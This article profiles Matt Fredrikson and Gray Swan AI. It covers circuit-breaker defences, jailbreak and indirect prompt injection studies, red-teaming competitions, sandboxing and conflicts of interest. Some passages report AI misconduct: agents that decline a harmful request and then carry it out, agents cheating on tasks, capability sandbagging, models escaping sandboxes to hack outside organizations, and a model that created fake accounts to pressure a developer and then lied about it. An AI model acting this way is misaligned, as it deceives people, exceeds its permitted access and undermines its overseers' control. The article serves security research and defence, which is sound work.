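Zou and colleagues also tried monitoring the model's representations without changing them. A small classifier read the model's internal state at each word and stopped the answer if it detected harm. On Mistral-7B, across five of the test conditions, the classifier cut average attack success from 80.6 to 14.3 percent, while circuit breakers cut it to 11.2 percent. The researchers noted that the classifier faced an easier test because none of the attackers knew it was there.

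The group also tested circuit breakers on a model that accepts images, which connected the work to Fredrikson's earlier research on adversarial examples. An attacker can alter an image so that a model given it complies with a harmful request. Under this attack, the original model complied with 91.0 percent of requests, and the model with circuit breakers complied with 14.3 percent. The authors acknowledged that this doesn't solve the older problem of adversarial examples. Circuit breakers need a kind of output that the model should never produce, and an image classifier has none, since a label such as "speed limit" is correct for some images. Circuit breakers also lack the proof that certified networks come with, so these figures show only how the model fared against the attacks that were tested.

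### Independent tests

In the abstract of a talk he probably gave at the University of Pennsylvania in April 2025, Fredrikson wrote that the findings from this line of work suggest robust safety in generative models "may be an attainable goal."

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) had already found a weakness in July 2024. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, they re-examined one of the nine attacks, in which the attacker directly changes the numbers that enter the model instead of using ordinary text. The original paper had reported success rates of 15.7 percent on Mistral and 9.6 percent on Llama. With a few changes to the attack, Schwinn and Geisler reached 100 percent on both, as well as on three other open models. They noted that the attack requires access to the model's weights, so the result is of little relevance to a commercial model behind a website. Zou and his coauthors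 had published their code and models, and Schwinn and Geisler thanked them for helping with the evaluation.

Conversations of several messages are a more ordinary danger, because anyone with access to a chatbot can hold one. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single exchanges. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), a team that included Fredrikson's former collaborator Zifan Wang hired experienced red teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Against four defences, the red teamers succeeded far more often over several messages than six automated attacks did. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested circuit breakers in automated conversations about ten harmful requests. Attempts on the protected Llama model succeeded 54.2 percent of the time,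 only slightly less often than on the unprotected one.

A broader test in October 2025 showed that circuit breakers could also be broken without longer conversations. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, and broke them all. Nasr and Carlini had co-written the 2023 attack paper with Fredrikson. By 2025 Nasr was at OpenAI and Carlini at Anthropic, and many of their coauthors worked at Google DeepMind. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues class circuit breakers with defences that train on known attacks, which doesn't fit the way Zou and colleagues built their training set. That label doesn't affect the result, which undermines the central argument for circuit breakers, that a defence aimed at harmful answers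 would hold whatever the attack.

The low rates in the table are therefore best read as resistance to attacks that predate the defence. This resistance is somewhat useful because many people who misuse a chatbot will copy a known jailbreak, but it is not robust safety against a determined attacker.

Other defences that rely on internal representations have had a similar history. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) re-tested JBShield, which had been reported to stop all attacks of a standard type, and found that attacks succeeded up to 53.4 percent of the time. The paper also introduced a replacement that follows the representations across several layers. An attacker with full knowledge of the replacement succeeded 7 percent of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is encouraging, but the defence's designers also ran the test, as with circuit breakers in 2024.

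Attacks spread over long conversations remain difficult to defend against, though newer defences do better. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-message jailbreaks, succeeded in 62.1 percent of attempts on an undefended Llama 3.1 model and in 18.1 and 24.0 percent with two recent defences. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) offers a possible reason. Throughout conversations with the models it examined, the internal direction that tracks harmful content was only weakly related to the one that tracks refusal. A defence that checks one direction at one moment could therefore easily miss an attack. The study found only a correlation and did not test any defences.

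*Constitutional adapters* (2026) compared defenses that adjust a model's weights or representations while it is in use. The best one stopped about 30 percentage points more multi-message attacks than the undefended model did. It was also over three times as effective as pushing the model along a single refusal direction, the simplest form of control by representation engineering.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), a study of models that hide what they can do, put circuit breaking to another use: locking a capability behind a password. A technique that recovered 99 percent of the capability from a simpler lock recovered none from this one, and further training recovered less than a fifth. The study notes that stronger attacks do break circuit breakers when the aim is a jailbreak.

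### From chatbots to agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a code editor or email. A chatbot can write a fraudulent email, but an agent can also send it. Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on 100 harmful requests that called for a tool. Even when forced to begin with a tool call, the model with circuit breakers complied with 14 percent of the requests, compared with 82 percent for the original model. But they tested only the model's first step, and an agent's task usually takes many.

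Fredrikson then helped write two studies of longer tasks, both presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. The first, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), was a joint project of Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and expands them to 440 by varying the detail and hints. One task is to find a forger and email an order for a fake passport. Each task also has a harmless version, which for this one is emailing a consulate about a lost passport. The tools are simulated so that nobody is harmed, and the agent earns points for each step it completes on a checklist.

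The harmless versions of the tasks let the researchers distinguish agents that refuse harmful requests from agents that can't do the tasks. If an agent fails both versions of a task, the result is not evidence about its safety.

Many models complied with malicious requests even without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1 percent of the malicious tasks, GPT-4o 48.9 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2 percent. With a jailbreak written for chatbots, refusals fell to 13.6 percent for GPT-4o and 16.7 percent for Claude. The jailbroken agents remained competent. On tasks it didn't refuse, Claude scored 81.9 percent, nearly the same as on the harmless versions of the tasks.

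To test whether the tools affected refusals, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote 76 of the tasks as questions a chatbot could answer in text. GPT-4o refused 72.7 percent of the requests in chat and 50.0 percent of the matching agent tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5 and 88.6 percent. A plain instruction to refuse malicious requests closed much of the gap. It raised GPT-4o's refusals on the full set of agent tasks to 82.6 percent, although it helped less with some models once the jailbreak was in place.

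The second study, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025), found a far larger gap. A team from Carnegie Mellon, the data company Scale AI and Gray Swan collected 100 harmful requests for a browser agent and built imitation websites, such as a copy of a social network, for 77 of them. They counted an attack as successful if the agent attempted the task, even if it didn't finish. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12 percent of the requests as a chatbot and 74 percent as a browser agent. When people reworded the requests that the agent had refused, the total reached 98 percent. The gap varied a great deal by model. Agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11 and 10 percent of the original requests.

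Kumar and colleagues looked for the cause by adding one feature of an agent at a time. Putting a long web page before each chat request had little effect on any model but Gemini, and offering the chatbot tools also had little effect. They suspected that developers had trained models to refuse using short chats, so the combination of a long record of past actions, a web page and a task to carry out was unfamiliar to the model. Chiang (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?*, pointed to the design of the agent software, including where it places the user's request and how it generates actions step by step. These explanations are compatible, and they suggest that a model's safety can depend on the software around it, which may be one reason the two studies measured such different gaps for GPT-4o. Chiang also warned that mock websites can give misleading results,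 an objection that applies to most of the tasks in Kumar's study and to the imitation tools in AgentHarm.

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and some have extended refusal training to agents. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes a small model that operates a computer and was trained to refuse seven categories of harmful browser task, using screenshots from the kind of work it would do. This training addresses the gap Kumar and colleagues suspected.

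People other than the user can still manipulate newer agents. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested browser agents with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads. These attacks succeeded 24.8 percent of the time against an agent built on GPT-5.2. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because the user in this test is innocent. Kumar and colleagues had seen agents apologize, decline a request and then carry it out anyway. A similar failure appeared in the newer tests, where an agent posted spam and then said it could not help with spam.

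## Founding and running Gray Swan AI

Fredrikson did much of his agent research at Gray Swan AI, which launched publicly in July 2024. The company lists Kolter, Fredrikson's co-founder, as chief scientist, but Kolter describes himself on his website as its chief technical advisor. Their student Zou has worked there since its first year.

Kolter explained the company's name in *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview with both founders. A gray swan is an unlikely disaster that people can see coming, unlike a black swan, which nobody foresees. Kolter expects the first major public breach through prompt injection to be a gray swan.

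In May 2026 the company raised $40 million from investors led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. The company's announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), reports more than 20 customers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It adds that 11 recent system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, cite Gray Swan's work. The data company Snowflake invested through its venture arm and offers Gray Swan's protection software on its platform.

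### Arena, Shade and Cygnal

Fredrikson described red teaming to Latent Space as an optimization problem in which you choose the output you want from a model, then search for an input that produces it. His reconstruction of faces from confidence scores had the same form. Gray Swan uses both people and software for the search, and trains its defence on what they find.

People compete for prize money on Gray Swan's Arena website by making AI models break their rules. According to Link, Arena has produced more than a million realistic attack records, and the company uses them to train its other two products, Shade and Cygnal.

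Shade is an automated red teamer. Kolter said that leading general-purpose models are bad at red teaming because their safety training makes them refuse to do it, so Gray Swan trains specialized models on the work of skilled people. He also said that Shade now breaks models better than people do. Fredrikson immediately qualified this, saying that Shade finds more breaks in a fixed time on a particular set of tasks, but "I don't think we're quite to superhuman levels."

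The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one Shade test of indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan collected 85 records of real work by coding agents and personal agents. For each record, it chose a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text and a harmful goal that an agent could achieve in one turn. It then replayed the record on the model under test with an injection written by Shade, and counted the attack as successful if the agent achieved the goal. The report advises caution in comparing models on this test, partly because Shade had trained against Claude models. Another developer's model might look safer only because Shade had trained less against similar models.

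Indirect prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent reads text from strangers, has access to private information and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of data theft but makes the agent less useful.

Cygnal is meant to let companies keep all three. It is a model that checks what an agent reads and is about to do against a policy that the customer writes in ordinary language. For example, a policy might forbid the agent to access a certain database or send a password to an unknown address. Cygnal is much smaller than the models it guards, so the checks add little cost.

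Fredrikson thinks a guardrail should step in if an agent's next action would break policy. A company may want to know that its coding agent has read a prompt injection, he said, but it would not want the agent to abandon three hours of work for that reason alone.

When the founders ran Shade on records of people using OpenClaw, a personal agent that users connect to many of their accounts and devices, it found a way to break every one. They said that Cygnal works well for coding agents, but acknowledged that it can't yet cover everything OpenClaw can do and that customers also need ordinary precautions such as access controls. Link claims that Cygnal is faster and more accurate than other products, but gives no figures.

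### The 2025 agent competition

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a month-long public competition, which Fredrikson and his colleagues reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the prizes totaled $171,800.

The organizers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and rules that the agent had to follow. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that could look up the records of 100 patients but had to keep each patient's records from the others. Contestants attacked 22 models, which were given false names. Automated judges ruled on the attacks, and experts from the UK institute could hear appeals.

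Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, breaking every model in every type of scenario. They succeeded 27.1 percent of the time when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, compared with 5.7 percent when they addressed the agent directly. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8 and 4.2 percent.

Those percentages are shares of user sessions. The success rate per attempt was lower, at about 3.4 percent (62,000 of 1.8 million). In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the results, Zou put the rate at one violation in 25 chats and called this "nowhere near the level of reliability that we want."

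The researchers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With a single try, an attacker could get a model to break the rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. Within ten tries, most models failed in nearly all of them. Two of the models had not been in the competition, so an attacker can reuse old attacks on models that nobody has yet targeted.

### The 2026 study of hidden attacks

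Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, asked whether an attacker could redirect an agent without its user noticing. Fredrikson and Kolter were the senior authors. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then replied to the user with no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

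In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The attack steals nothing, so it could succeed even without the full trifecta. It would also be hard to catch by judging planned actions, because the assistant might have a proper reason to mark an email as read.

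The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker seldom would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They did not test attacks over several turns.

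The researchers also retried 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios against nine models, which suggests models from different developers share some weaknesses.

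More capable models were only slightly more resistant to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The correlation was −0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse relation. If there were no link, chance would still produce a correlation this large about three times in ten.

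Fredrikson told Latent Space that "you essentially don't see a correlation" in these data. That describes the chart fairly, but 13 models are too few to rule out a strong link between capability and resistance to attack. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones resisted better. But attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Kimi K2, which had a similar science score. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a developer's training methods probably matter more than capability.

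### People compared with browser agents

Gray Swan also compared agents with people. In its Human Browser Agent Robustness Challenge, either a gig worker or a browser agent carried out tasks on the web. Attackers knew which one they faced and could choose between phishing a person and injecting instructions into an agent.

Fredrikson told Latent Space that skilled attackers deceived the people 60 to 70 percent of the time. Some agents were easy to fool, but attackers succeeded only a handful of times against the two or so strongest models, which surprised him. People came fourth in a ranking that included the models.

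He said that agents and people fall for different things, and that some leading models still obey crude messages no person would believe. He did not conclude that agents are now safer than people. He gave these results in conversation and did not say how many participants or attempts there were, so they are weaker evidence than the results of the two published competitions.

### Arena's relaunch and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

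On October 20, 2026, the company relaunched Arena with its largest competition so far, on indirect prompt injection. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes.

Fredrikson told Kahn that breaking AI models had become harder since the first competition in September 2024. Contestants in that competition broke some Chinese open models within minutes, and could usually break even models from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. The top performer was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots. Developers have since made their models much more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it.

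This is a problem for a company that trains its products on people's attacks. Link's figure of more than 15,000 people attacking models on Arena counts members of an online chat group, and far fewer enter any one competition. Fredrikson said the group would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep its members engaged. The new Arena offers beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into professional testing.

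Gray Swan publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models in early December 2026. By then, Arena had held 19 competitions, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. The table shows three results for recent models. The misuse columns give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with such a weapon. The last column gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

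| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

In a competition that ended on November 27, attackers' success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even if each attempt independently had a 1.4 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

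### Fredrikson on repairing and containing AI systems

Fredrikson does not think people can yet fix AI systems the way they fix ordinary software. He gave the example of a buffer overflow, a common bug in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. A programmer can add a length check or rewrite the code in a safer language. He told Latent Space that nobody has such a clear remedy for a model that obeys a planted instruction, and that researchers are still learning how to make models more robust.

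He is more hopeful about the software around the model. Formal verification, which he trained in, can give very strong assurances, but few companies use it because the code can take 10 or 20 times as long to write. If agents become good at writing such code, he suggested, people could describe what they want in English and have the agent write a secure program. A proof could guarantee that a program that handles strangers' text has no access to passwords, which would remove one part of the trifecta, though it would not help an agent judge which emails to trust.

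Fredrikson also discussed the sandbox escapes of summer 2026 in a September 24 CyberScoop podcast, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems. According to Semafor, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models hacked into external organizations. Fredrikson explained that the escapes happened during tests of hacking ability, with the models' guardrails off, and not during safety testing. He argued that anyone who runs a capable model on their own infrastructure now needs stricter minimum precautions.

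His account helps explain why the models were hacking, but not why the sandboxes failed to contain them. It also doesn't cover everything that happened in such tests. According to Semafor, the UK AI Security Institute found that during a test of offensive skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos created fake accounts to press a human developer to accept malicious code and then lied about it.

Gray Swan faces the same risk, since it sometimes tests models without guardrails in private arenas. Fredrikson told Kahn that participants in these arenas are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements. He also said that the company and outside specialists try to break out of its test environments, and that the company monitors agents for signs of escape.

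### Conflicts of interest

The first accusation came within days of the company's launch, when Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Dan Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan while he was an executive at the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The bill would have required some companies to undergo audits, and Pirate Wires suggested that Gray Swan's tools could supply the data for them.

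Gray Swan (2024) replied six days later. It described Hendrycks as an adviser and announced that he would give up his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict," and continue without pay. The company took no position on the bill and promised not to become a compliance auditor. Fortune (2024) also reported Hendrycks's pledge to divest. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which defended him, valued the AI company shares he gave away at about $20 million. California's governor vetoed the bill that September.

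A broader conflict of interest remains, because Gray Swan sells protection against the risks it measures. Both competition papers conclude that AI systems need defences beyond the model's training, which is the main argument for buying Cygnal. The founders discuss the connection openly. Kolter told Latent Space that an insurer could use Shade to assess a company's AI systems and then prescribe a product like Cygnal if the risk was too high. He added that Gray Swan should not be the only provider.

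Nasr, Carlini and their colleagues also broke every defence they tested, so the basic finding does not depend on Gray Swan's evidence alone. The company's commercial interest is more likely to affect what it emphasises, for instance when it presents an inconclusive correlation as evidence that better models will not solve the problem.

Gray Swan also tests models for paying laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios in the 2026 study. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among its authors, and the paper lists their employers. The organizers limited favouritism by hiding the models' names from contestants. Models from Amazon and Meta were among the more vulnerable, so helping with the design did not guarantee a good result.

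Outsiders can't easily repeat the work. Gray Swan published only 95 of the successful attacks, all against Qwen, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes. It also keeps the tracker's test questions private so developers can't train on them. The tracker has an independence policy and a way to report errors.

Even less is public about the tests that AI labs commission before releasing a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists Gray Swan among the outside testers. In at least one arrangement it covers, evaluators could publish their findings only after the developer had reviewed and possibly redacted them.

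Kolter's position is the most delicate because he sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee, while his own company sells to OpenAI and publishes comparisons of OpenAI's models with those of competitors. He discloses both roles on his website, but the 2026 paper lists him only under Gray Swan. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in that paper, so the results did not favour OpenAI over everyone else.
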